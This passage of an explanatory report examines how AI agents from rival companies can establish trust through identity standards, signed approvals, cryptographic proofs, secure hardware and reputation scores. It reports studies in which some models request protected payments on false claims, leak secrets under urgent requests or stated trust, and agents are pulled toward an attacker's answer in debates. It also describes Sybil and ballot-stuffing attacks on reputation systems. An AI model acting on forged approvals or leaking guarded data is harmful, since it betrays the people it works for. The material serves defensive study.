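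### The state of the standards

Standards bodies are mostly still collecting views or adapting existing tools. NIST launched its initiative on AI agents on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to seek views on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST took comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026). The centre has since published a summary of the comments, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. But the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description as a later step.

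*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and four security and identity companies, wrote the July version. It explains how to apply existing standards such as OAuth, which gives a program limited access to someone's account, and defines no new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and work continues under a new name. Work on tracing what agents do across several organisations is at an earlier stage. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session on it in May. The IETF declined the request in July, although Flanagan reports that a session with the same title took place at the later meeting in San Francisco.

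NIST considers existing standards a good starting point inside companies, which control the agents they deploy. A shop dealing with consumers' agents may struggle even to tell an agent from a person. FIDO, an industry alliance, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as "still in early phases". In a reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) called the identity systems that agents rely on "still maturing".

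*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that developers have largely settled on A2A for communication and MCP for tools, but that many approaches to identity and delegation still compete. The most downloaded of these, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent that makes a request but not the party it acts for or what that party authorised. Edwards runs two companies in this field and so has an interest in the lack of a shared standard, but the narrow scope of Web Bot Auth is easy to verify.

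### Delivering, approving and acting

Suppose these standards were finished and the buyer could identify every agent and check every signature. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, show how much would still be open. Their example is a $100 expense claim. The company's ledger shows that the expense is not approved, but an agent receives a signed message saying that it is. Whether the company pays depends on three separate structures:

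- The communication graph specifies which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorisation hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers who can approve it together. (A hypergraph is a graph whose links can join more than two members.)
- The execution graph specifies which agents can request the action from a tool, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

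One agent may forward the approval without any right to sign it. Another may have the right to sign but no access to the payment tool. The tool pays only if the approval passes a fixed check:

valid approval = correctly bound AND fresh AND signed by at least one qualified group

"Correctly bound" means that the signatures cover a specific claim, expense and action, so nobody can reuse them for another expense. "Fresh" means that the approval hasn't expired. The tool doesn't check the ledger, so it can accept a false claim if two dishonest signers approve it.

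Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the smallest number of signers whose compromise is enough to produce a valid approval of a false claim:

authority cut of action x = min |Q|, over all groups Q that can approve x

They tested the first three rules below. The last one shows how an exception changes the result.

| Who must sign | Authority cut | Absent signers the rule can always tolerate |
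|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1 | 0 |
| Both of two people | 2 | 0 |
| Any two of three people | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three people, or the director alone | 1 | 2 |

The cut is a minimum, so the easiest route determines it. If a company lets its director act alone in an emergency, its cut returns to one, however many signatures its normal procedure requires.

The cut depends on three assumptions: signers control their keys independently, nobody can forge signatures, and honest signers do not approve false claims without support. If two signing agents run on the same model, one planted sentence may mislead both, which reduces the effective cut to one. Human signers can also produce valid signatures without considering what they approve. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

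Among rivals, a signer may also gain from a false claim. Suppose the marketplace releases the buyer's money once any two of the buyer, the wholesaler and the carrier confirm delivery. A false confirmation then requires two signers, but the wholesaler wants the money and may be the carrier's best customer, so the buyer should probably count the wholesaler and carrier as one party.

### How models respond to approvals

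Zhu and colleagues then tested how models respond to such messages. They created pairs of tasks with identical text, where the claim was true in one version and false in the other. A model could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. They recorded what each model requested separately from what the tool carried out.

In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the approvals were invalid and the claims false. Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool necessarily carried out none of these requests, because the researchers had programmed it to reject every invalid approval. This confirms that a fixed program can block the requests of a model that accepts false claims, but only if every route to the action goes through that program.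 A company that measured only completed payments would see no difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick until it connected them to a tool without the check.

Models also can't replace the tool, because they can read a date but can't see that a signature is mathematically wrong. Of ten defects, only the reuse of a visibly expired approval had a large effect in at least three models. It reduced requests by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama.

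A valid signature can make models more willing to act on a false claim. In a study with 24 tasks, a message from an authenticated sender with delegated authority raised requests on false claims by 33.3 to 41.7 points for Claude and 33.3 to 37.5 for Nemotron, compared with an unsigned message. Requests on true claims rose about as much, so the difference between the two stayed within 4.2 points. The true and false versions had the same text, so the models could not tell them apart. Relying more on signed messages can be reasonable, since in many workplaces they are probably true more often, but the result shows that a compromised signer can exploit this reliance.

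That study changed the sender's identity and authority together. A second study, with 60 tasks and no power to act attached to any message, varied the cues separately. These are the shares of false claims on which each model requested the action:

| What accompanied the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Official-sounding words | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
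| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| An outdated or out-of-scope credential | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Irrelevant metadata | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity made Nemotron stop acting on both true and false claims, while meaningless metadata made it act more, so its response cannot be a judgement about the sender's authority. A company that adds identity details to its messages so that other companies' agents will treat them properly has no good way to predict the effect.

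The route a message took made little difference if its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons across four models met the researchers' threshold for a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, one route reduced payments on false claims by 33.3 points relative to another for GPT-5.4, but increased them by 6.7 points for Llama. Signed approvals seem to be relayed more reliably than the text around them, since at least 97.5% of valid approvals survived on every reported route.

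The authority cut limits what others can forge, but it does not control what a model requests. Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of trials with false claims even when no signer was compromised. Claude made no such requests until enough signers were compromised. It then made them in 40.0% of trials under the one-signer rule and 33.3% when two named people had to sign. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude was so cautious that it acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

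The clearest demonstration of the cut comes from Llama alone. The system paid every false claim when enough signers were compromised, and none when too few were. But the researchers had excluded Claude and Nemotron for failing the pilot's behavioural requirements, so they had partly selected for the behaviour they then observed. Llama was not careful elsewhere, with a 98.3% rate for unsigned claims. All the tasks were synthetic, and an attempt to test the three structures together failed a data check. The percentages therefore show how differently models can treat the same approval, but not how often this goes wrong in real companies.

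### Zero-knowledge proofs

An approval shows what signers endorsed. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. Suppose the wholesaler says that two fabric samples differ, but the buyer can't see any difference. The buyer holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The wholesaler can always answer correctly if the samples differ, but otherwise has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the buyer is convinced that the samples differ but hasn't learned how.

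Cryptographers have ways to do the same for computer programs, including AI models. The wholesaler first publishes a hash h of its model's weights, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights did. With each offer, it then proves the following statement:

the wholesaler knows weights w such that hash(w) = h and model(w, input) = offer

If the auditor's certificate contains the same h, the buyer knows that the audited model produced this offer, and the wholesaler can keep the model's weights secret. The check would expose an overnight switch to a cheaper model. But a language model's output usually depends partly on random choices. Unless the proof also fixes those choices, the wholesaler can run the model a hundred times and send the offer it likes best, with a valid proof. It could also put misleading instructions in a private part of the input.

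Hu and Rong warn that such proofs take a lot of computation and suggest keeping them for high-impact steps. Proving a simple limit is much easier than proving a whole model run. The company could sign a sealed version of its $8,000 ceiling, and the purchasing agent could prove that an order for $7,600 is within it. The seller would learn that the agent has the necessary authority without learning the ceiling. To keep the seller from probing for the ceiling, the agent should provide a proof only for a price it has already decided to offer.

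The buyer no longer has to trust the wholesaler about the computation, but must trust the cryptography and whoever turned the promise into a mathematical statement. If that person left out the delivery charge, the order could exceed the limit even though the proof was correct.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it accepts. This process, called remote attestation, avoids having to prove every step of the computation mathematically. Chip makers have begun to offer related products for agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines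 software controls with optional hardware monitoring.

Attestation moves the buyer's trust to the manufacturer, its supply chain and whoever reviewed the program with that hash. Hu and Rong also mention side channels, through which an attacker can infer secrets from signs such as how long an operation takes. Side channels are a particular concern when the wholesaler owns the computer, because the party the buyer doubts then has physical access to it. If every company relies on the same chip maker, one flaw could affect all their agents at once.

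Hardware attestation covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the sales agent's program runs there but sends each question to a model elsewhere, the attestation covers the program but not the model. With both hardware and mathematical proofs, an agent can also choose which evidence to show. The wholesaler could supply proofs for its successful deliveries and none for the rest, unless it has to number every transaction so that gaps are visible.

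ERC-8004 also allows validators to rerun a task, with their own deposits at risk. Rerunning suits calculations that always give the same result. But two runs of a language model may produce different offers even if nobody cheated, so a validator would need to judge whether the difference matters.

### Sound judgement and true claims

Hu and Rong observe that proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment. An agent can prove that it followed a harmful policy exactly. A proof needs a specification to check against, and no specification exists for good judgement. The purchasing agent can prove that $7,600 is less than $8,000, but not that $7,600 was a sensible price for these chairs, or that it was right to believe the seller's warning that stock was running out.

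*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests signed credentials for specific capabilities. For example, an auditor could certify that the purchasing agent got good prices in 500 test negotiations. The certificate would be useful evidence, but it would cover only the tasks tested. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of blockchain-based schemes, lists verifying agents' capabilities as a question for future research. It also finds that most existing work consists of local protocols, architectural proposals or single prototypes.

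A credential cannot make a claim about the world true. If the sales agent signs "40 chairs in stock", the buyer can later prove that the agent said so, which may help in a dispute. A second signature from the warehouse adds evidence that the chairs are there only if someone at the warehouse counted them independently. A sensor on the shelves could do the counting instead, but the buyer would then have to trust whoever installed it.

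Direct access to a reliable record would be better than more signatures. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the tool refused 257 requests. When the researchers then gave the models an up-to-date copy of the authoritative record, the models chose a safe next step in all 257 cases. With an expense claim, the company owns the ledger and can open it to its agent. In the chair purchase, however, the wholesaler owns the stock record and decides what to enter in it. A signed extract would prove what the record contains, but the buyer could confirm the number of chairs only on delivery, after it had turned down the other offers.

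## Can reputation show which unknown agents to trust?

Before the buyer turns down its other offers, it can ask how the wholesaler's sales agent treated earlier customers. This requires no access to the wholesaler's systems and can provide evidence of the agent's conduct, which signatures reveal little about. But the answers come from strangers, and the wholesaler may have written some of them under other names.

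### Turning reports into a score

The simplest model counts good and bad reports. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, assume that an agent behaves well with some unknown probability. Before any reports arrive, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad reports, the likely values follow a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the mean of that distribution is the agent's expected score:

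score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no reports scores 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad scores 0.8. Adding 1 to the number of good reports and 2 to the total keeps a short record from looking too good, so a single good report gives 0.67 instead of 1. A report can also be partly good. If the chairs arrive two days late, the buyer might enter 0.7 good and 0.3 bad. The score alone doesn't show how much evidence there is, since three good reports and a record of 79 good and 19 bad both give 0.8. The beta distribution is much wider in the first case, so a careful buyer would look at its spread as well as its mean.

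Jøsang and Ismail combine reports from several sources by adding them up, which is valid only if the reports are independent. They also give older reports less weight. Suppose the sales agent has 50 good reports when a faulty update brings five bad ones. If all reports count equally, its score is still 0.89. If each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.8, the score drops to 0.38. However, the same rule raises the score of an agent with 50 bad reports to 0.62 after five good ones, so dishonest agents also recover faster.

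The formula is easy to manipulate. The attacks below have standard names, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists along with the Sybil attack:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot stuffing: inventing praise | 8 good, 2 bad: 0.75 | 30 invented good reports: 0.93 |
| Bad-mouthing: inventing complaints about a competitor | 8 good, 2 bad: 0.75 | 30 invented bad reports: 0.21 |
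| Whitewashing: dropping a bad name | 1 good, 4 bad: 0.29 | A new name: 0.5 |
| Oscillation: building a record, then exploiting it | 40 small orders filled honestly: 0.98 | One large order betrayed: 0.95 |

Oscillation may harm victims the most, even though it lowers an agent's score the least. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. A marketplace can reduce this problem by giving large deals more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, but then an agent that has made only small sales has very little record.

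Another defence is to discount each report by the reputation of whoever sent it. If the sender has R good and S bad reports, Jøsang and Ismail's rule gives one good report from that sender a weight of

2R / (3(S + 2) + 2R)

A report from a sender with eight good reports and two bad ones counts as 0.57 of a report, and one from a brand-new account counts as nothing. The thirty invented accounts would therefore have no effect until somebody with a reputation vouched for them, which the sales agent could do itself. If it gives each account one good report, each account's praise counts as 0.16 of a report, and together they raise the sales agent's score from 0.75 to 0.82. Repeated praise would raise it further. Discounting also makes it hard to start a new marketplace, because no reports count until someone decides whose opinion to accept first.

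### Using more than ratings

A buyer who has never met a seller may still know something about it. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, designed a model for open systems in which agents belong to different owners and can come and go. It combines four sources:

- Direct experience, such as the company's earlier orders from this sales agent.
- Roles, such as a rule that agents of registered wholesalers usually deliver.
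- Witnesses, such as other buyers.
- Certified references, which third parties have given the agent.

A buyer with several sources can often form some estimate of a seller's trustworthiness even if one source has no information. But conflicts of interest affect most sources. A competing buyer may criticize a good wholesaler to keep the wholesaler's stock available, and the wholesaler will show its most flattering references. Direct experience avoids both problems, but a company that buys office chairs every few years has little of it.

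*Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, the thesis that develops FIRE, therefore adds a model of each witness's credibility. An agent can learn that a witness exaggerates by dealing with the sellers the witness praised and comparing the results with the praise. This works for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a day, but the chair buyer would have to make several bad purchases before it knew which witnesses to ignore.

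### One score for everyone

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted every participant to benefit from everyone else's experience. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious members offered fake files. Each member i subtracts its bad downloads from member j from its good ones to get a local score sᵢⱼ. Negative scores become zero, and i divides the rest by their sum:

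cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / sum over all k of max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Each member has one unit of trust to share out, so attackers gain nothing by giving each other a million points. The division also loses information. A known cheat and a complete stranger both get zero, and two members with equal shares could be equally good or equally bad.

A member's global score is then the trust it receives from all members, weighted by their own global scores. Since every score depends on the others, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats one step until the scores settle:

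new tⱼ = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a × pⱼ

Here tⱼ is member j's global score, and pⱼ is its share of a fixed bonus for "pre-trusted" members. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets the size of this bonus. One can picture a walker who moves from member to member, choosing each step in proportion to the trust shares. Without the bonus, a walker who entered a group of colluders that trust only each other would never leave. With the bonus, the walker jumps to a pre-trusted member with probability a at every step.

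In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of members colluded. However, Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members "essential" and stress that none must belong to a group of colluders. They suggest choosing very few, for example the network's designers, and leave other ways of choosing them to later research.

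Among rivals, this choice can decide the outcome. Suppose that a marketplace has two camps, one of agents close to the buyer and one of agents close to the wholesaler. Every agent gives 90% of its trust to its own camp and 10% to the other, and a is 0.2. If m is the buyer's camp's share of all trust, and q is its share of the pre-trusted bonus, the scores settle when

m = 0.8 × (0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)) + 0.2q

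| Who is pre-trusted | Trust in the buyer's camp | Trust in the wholesaler's camp |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents from the buyer's camp | 78% | 22% |
| Half from each camp | 50% | 50% |
| Only agents from the wholesaler's camp | 22% | 78% |

All three rows use the same ratings. The marketplace's operator could pick the pre-trusted agents, but it earns a commission and may prefer sellers with high turnover. Kamvar and colleagues justify trusting a network's founders by arguing that they have less motive to destroy what they built, but an operator can favour some customers without destroying the marketplace. The fifty-fifty split would be a poor choice if one camp consisted mostly of invented agents, even though it looks fair.

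### Why trust does not simply pass along a chain

EigenTrust also assumes that members who provide genuine files are likely to report honestly about others. That is plausible for file sharing but less so for commerce. The wholesaler might deliver excellent chairs and still recommend a poor carrier that pays it a referral fee.

A shouldn't necessarily trust C just because A trusts B and B trusts C. B may know C only from small orders, or be able to absorb a loss that would ruin A. B may also trust C because C depends on B's business, which gives C no reason to treat A well. Some systems multiply trust scores along a chain, so that three links of 0.9 give 0.73. But if the scores rate different tasks, such as delivering chairs, recommending carriers and driving a lorry, their product isn't the probability of any outcome A needs to predict.

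Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, also raise an objection about consent. They call it "unintensional transitivity" when B can in effect add to A's trust assumptions without A's agreement, and sometimes without A noticing. If the buyer accepts any carrier that the wholesaler rates highly, the wholesaler can make the buyer's delivery depend on a company the buyer has never heard of. Christianson and Harbison argue that proofs of this kind of transitivity rest on logical assumptions that nobody needs to accept.

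Their objection uses trust in the security engineer's sense, where less trust is better. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) explains that reputation systems usually treat trust as desirable, and trust is easier to pass on if it is transitive. Under either view, a buyer can use the wholesaler's recommendation as evidence, but it should keep a separate score for the wholesaler's recommendations and decide for itself whether to depend on the carrier.

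### What the theory rules out

Every model so far works better if each name belongs to a different party. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed in 2002 how hard this is to ensure without an authority that certifies identities. His model is generous to the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. A newcomer must prove that it is distinct by doing something that one party could not do twice, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur derives four limits:

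- A party with 100 times the resources of the weakest member can pass as 100 members.
- If newcomers take the test at different times, one party can pass it again and again under new names.
- If three members' word is enough to admit a newcomer, three colluding members can admit any number of invented ones.
- If members do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak attacker can pass as several. With 60 honest members and three vouchers required, it can pass as 20.

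Companies differ enormously in computing power, and a global market cannot test everyone at the same moment. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible in practice unless some authority vouches for identities. This authority may be easy to overlook. For example, some systems identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates them.

Reid and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise existing agents, so it may not need to invent identities. They cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate, and those agents used confident arguments to pull the others towards the attacker's answer. Checking that every agent has a different owner would not detect this attack, because the compromised agents still have different owners.

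Renaming causes a different kind of loss. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of players who meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who recently broke the rules, and full cooperation is stable as long as players stay in the game long enough on average.

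If players can change names freely, they can cheat and return as newcomers. Full cooperation is still possible in theory, for instance if everybody stops cooperating forever after a single betrayal, but under that rule one malicious player or one typing error would end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick proved that when there is a small chance of mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which established players treat newcomers badly for a while.

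The beta model can illustrate how these dues burden honest newcomers. If the marketplace starts newcomers at 0.1 by using (r + 0.2) / (r + s + 2), the agent with one good report and four bad ones scores 0.17, so taking a new name would lower its score. But an honest newcomer needs six good reports to reach 0.75, compared with two under the original formula, and it must win those six orders while buyers regard it as a probable cheat.

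Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which makes every new name expensive but also keeps out honest participants who expect to earn little. The second is a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market, unconnected to their real name. This protects privacy and removes the benefit of renaming, but it requires a certificate provider, the kind of authority that Douceur found necessary. A company could still obtain several certificates through subsidiaries, unless the provider traced who owned the subsidiaries.

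### Scores that depend on who asks

A rating rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all participants alike. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) recounts Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman's 2005 proof that no symmetric rule can resist false identities. This is because an attacker can invent a copy of the entire market, with a double of every agent and every rating, and a symmetric rule has to give the best agent's double the same score as the original.

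Cheng and Friedman also found conditions under which asymmetric rules can resist Sybil attacks. Such rules calculate scores starting from a particular participant, so an invented copy of the market gets no credit unless somebody in the real one has rated its members. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, by Traupman, calls full personalisation necessary for a Sybil-proof system. With personal scores, the buyer and the wholesaler do not have to agree on whom to pre-trust, because each starts from its own experience. But they may score the same carrier differently, and a company with no experience has no basis for its scores.

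A well-known personal rule uses maximum flow. It treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the buyer. An attacker's false identities can receive only what flows through the attacker's real connections, so none of them can score higher than the attacker could alone.

Stannat and colleagues show that this may still be too weak, because an attacker who scores 5 can create 100 false identities that each score 5 as well and together obtain a hundred times as much from the network. They call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker's gain, relative to the honest work it put in, grows without limit as it adds identities. By counting this work against the gain, they overturned an earlier proof by Seuken and Parkes that such attacks are unavoidable for a broad class of rules, and derived conditions that prevent them. But they assume that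 some other mechanism makes everyone report their dealings honestly, which is much of what rival companies would need in the first place.

### Language-model agents and their track records

Reputation helps only if an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. Suppose the sales agent has 200 good reports and keeps them when the wholesaler switches it to a cheaper model that fails every order. Its beta score starts at 0.995 and falls below 0.9 only after 22 failures. So a record that protects buyers against an occasional mistake also protects the wholesaler from the consequences of a bad update.

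Each possible owner of the record has a different weakness:

| The record attaches to | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The model | A careless company's agent inherits the good results of careful companies that use the same model |
| The exact program and instructions | Every small update erases the record, so bad agents can shed theirs by changing a sentence |
| The operator | One score covers both a well-tested agent and an experimental one |
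| The principal | A reliable company's new agent looks reliable before anyone has tried it |

A compromise is to carry over part of the record. If the new version kept a tenth of its predecessor's 200 good reports, its score would start at 0.95, and two failures would bring it below 0.9. But the right fraction depends on how much the update changed. A new greeting might justify keeping the whole record, and a new model almost none of it. Only the wholesaler knows what changed, and it has reason to call every change minor after good reports and major after bad ones.

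One person can also easily create many agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, let agents vote on each other's posts and earn reputation points called karma. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers accessed the site's database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and people could post while pretending to be agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

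The ratio shows that counting agents on such a site is a poor way to tell how many independent parties agree. Running 88 agents isn't dishonest in itself, and an average doesn't show how many owners ran large fleets. Wiz also found keys that would have let an attacker take over any account, including those with the most karma. A stolen account has a genuine record, so none of the scoring rules above would detect the theft.

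### What current registries contain

The largest public test of agent reputation so far is ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registries of agents. Clients can leave a numerical score for any registered agent, and anyone can read it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all activity on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
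| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry blocks an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can easily rate it from another account. A single report can shift the overall score, and few reports refer to a deal that anyone can verify. Scores are also not comparable, because one client may be rating speed and another accuracy. The study concludes that the registry cannot currently serve as a trust signal. Flagging relies on patterns of behaviour, so some flagged reviewers may be honest. Even if many were flagged wrongly, most ratings on Base would still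 have little support, and the cost figures do not depend on flagging.

Each identity in the registry is also a token that its owner can transfer. A company with no customers could buy an agent with a good record, keep the identity and replace everything behind it.

Counting how often other agents use a service works little better than counting reviews. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a market containing 5 to 10 Sybil agents that preferred to call one another and were slightly slower and riskier than average. A ranking based only on usage gave these agents more weight than any of the other three rankings tested did. A ranking that also considered competence, cost and risk gave them much less. But that ranking could draw on measures of performance, while the chair buyer learns how good the chairs are only after delivery.

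### Reputation from payments

A payment to someone else is harder to fake than praise. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments as evidence rather than ratings. Its data cover 66 million payments that agents made over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. The payments went through x402, a system that lets an agent pay for an online service as part of a web request.

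Their method starts from sellers that the buyer already pays. It looks for other customers of those sellers, then for new sellers that those customers also pay. Suppose the company has spent $50 with a translation service, and another customer has spent $20 there and $30 with an unknown data service. The route to the data service can carry

min($50, $20, $30) = $20

A maximum-flow rating combines all such routes. An attacker who owns the data service can pay itself $30 as often as it likes for little more than transaction fees. But it has to spend $20 at the translation service, which it doesn't control, to create the $20 link.

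The basic version often gives several sellers the same score, because each can reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending. Ramji and colleagues therefore developed two looser versions that distinguish sellers better. For 23.6% of buyers, the top-ranked seller in the better one was the seller they chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by usage. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating this version cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends whatever similar customers use.

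This is a considerable improvement on a registry where a reputation costs less than six cents, but the test measured which seller a buyer paid next, not whether that seller delivered. It would therefore count a fraudulent seller as a successful prediction for as long as buyers kept paying it. The security proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, but an attacker could become one of them by first providing an honest service for one cent.

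For expensive purchases, a bigger problem is that the cost of an attack depends on the buyer's past spending, while the gain depends on its next order. The average buyer in the data spent about $37, and 20% of that is about $7.50. An attacker would gladly pay that to win an $8,000 order for chairs it does not have. Its payments to honest sellers might even buy services it can use. The method therefore suits the tiny, frequent purchases it was built for. Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which benefits if such markets grow because most x402 payments use its digital currency.

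### Sharing a record without a central authority

Anduin can do without a central scorekeeper because x402 payments are public, but many companies would not accept public payments. If the purchasing agent's payments were visible, every wholesaler could see which suppliers it used and how much it spent with each, and a competitor could work out when the buyer was expanding. The marketplace's operator could keep the payments private and publish only scores, but the buyer and the wholesaler would then have to trust the operator's calculations and its choice of whom to believe.

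The wholesaler could instead collect signed receipts from its customers and show them to new customers. This would not need a public ledger or an operator. But even if the receipts were numbered so that missing ones would be noticed, the wholesaler could start a second series under a new name whenever the first went badly.

Zero-knowledge proofs could let a customer show that it had paid a seller and was dissatisfied without revealing its identity, but they would not show that the customer was independent of the seller. If the marketplace charged a 5% commission, the wholesaler could buy its own chairs for $10 and write a verified review, losing only the 50-cent commission. Counting only reviews of orders above $8,000 would raise the cost of each fake review to over $400, but it would also exclude the records of honest sellers that have so far received only small orders.

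## How well do language-model agents judge whom to trust?

When a buyer has no reliable record of a seller, its purchasing agent has to judge the seller from their conversation. The agent must decide whether to believe the seller's claim that 40 chairs are in stock, and how much to reveal in return. Both decisions depend on the language model behind the agent.

### Trust as a sentence in the prompt

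*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an agent gives away when its instructions tell it to trust another agent. One agent, the custodian, guards something sensitive, such as a door code or employees' salaries, and another, the seeker, asks for help. The 19 scenarios are set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition or in a colony on Mars. In one, a gold warehouse catches fire and an employee asks the manager for the code to save the gold. The researchers used three trust levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and four models, and ran one of the models, DeepSeek, in three agent frameworks. This produced 1,488 conversations, or about four for each combination of scenario, trust level and system.

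The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the custodian reveals more than the task requires. "Authorisation drift" is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels:

drift = average of (rate at one trust level − mean rate)²

| Model and framework | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
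| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% | 0.007 |

Drift does not track anyone's permissions, despite its name. DeepSeek in AutoGen has the lowest drift in the table because it leaked so much even at low trust, and a system that leaked every time would have a drift of zero. The paper also reports a drift of 0.030 for the third framework, LangGraph, which looks wrong because its rates of 26%, 46% and 47% give 0.009.

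The paradox in the paper's title is that trust supposedly helps agents finish tasks but also makes them leak information. The paper gives evidence only for the leaks. The success rates it reports for Llama, which rise to 0.71 at high trust, are the same numbers as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the paper defines no separate measure of success.

The trust level is also a doubtful measure of trust. It is set by sentences in the custodian's prompt, such as "You don't trust Jay at all" or "you trust Jay very much". Jay, the seeker, has the same instructions at every level and so is no more trustworthy at 0.9 than at 0.1. A custodian that gives Jay the code may just be doing what its prompt implies. Some versions add reasons, such as many successful missions together or past misuse of medical supplies, which mixes an instruction with evidence. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a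 model reacts to a statement about trust, rather than whether it can work out who deserves trust.

That reaction still matters for security, because a counterparty can make such statements too. Leaks were also more common in emergencies and unexpected requests (41%) than when the seeker impersonated someone (20%), so a plausible urgent request may be more dangerous than an obvious trick. Xu, Qi and colleagues tried two defences. Splitting the secret between several custodians reduced Llama's leaks at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised them at low trust from 5% to 15%, partly because the extra messages counted as slight exposure. Adding a guardian agent to check requests reduced leaks at high trust to 36%.

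### Stated trust and trusting behaviour

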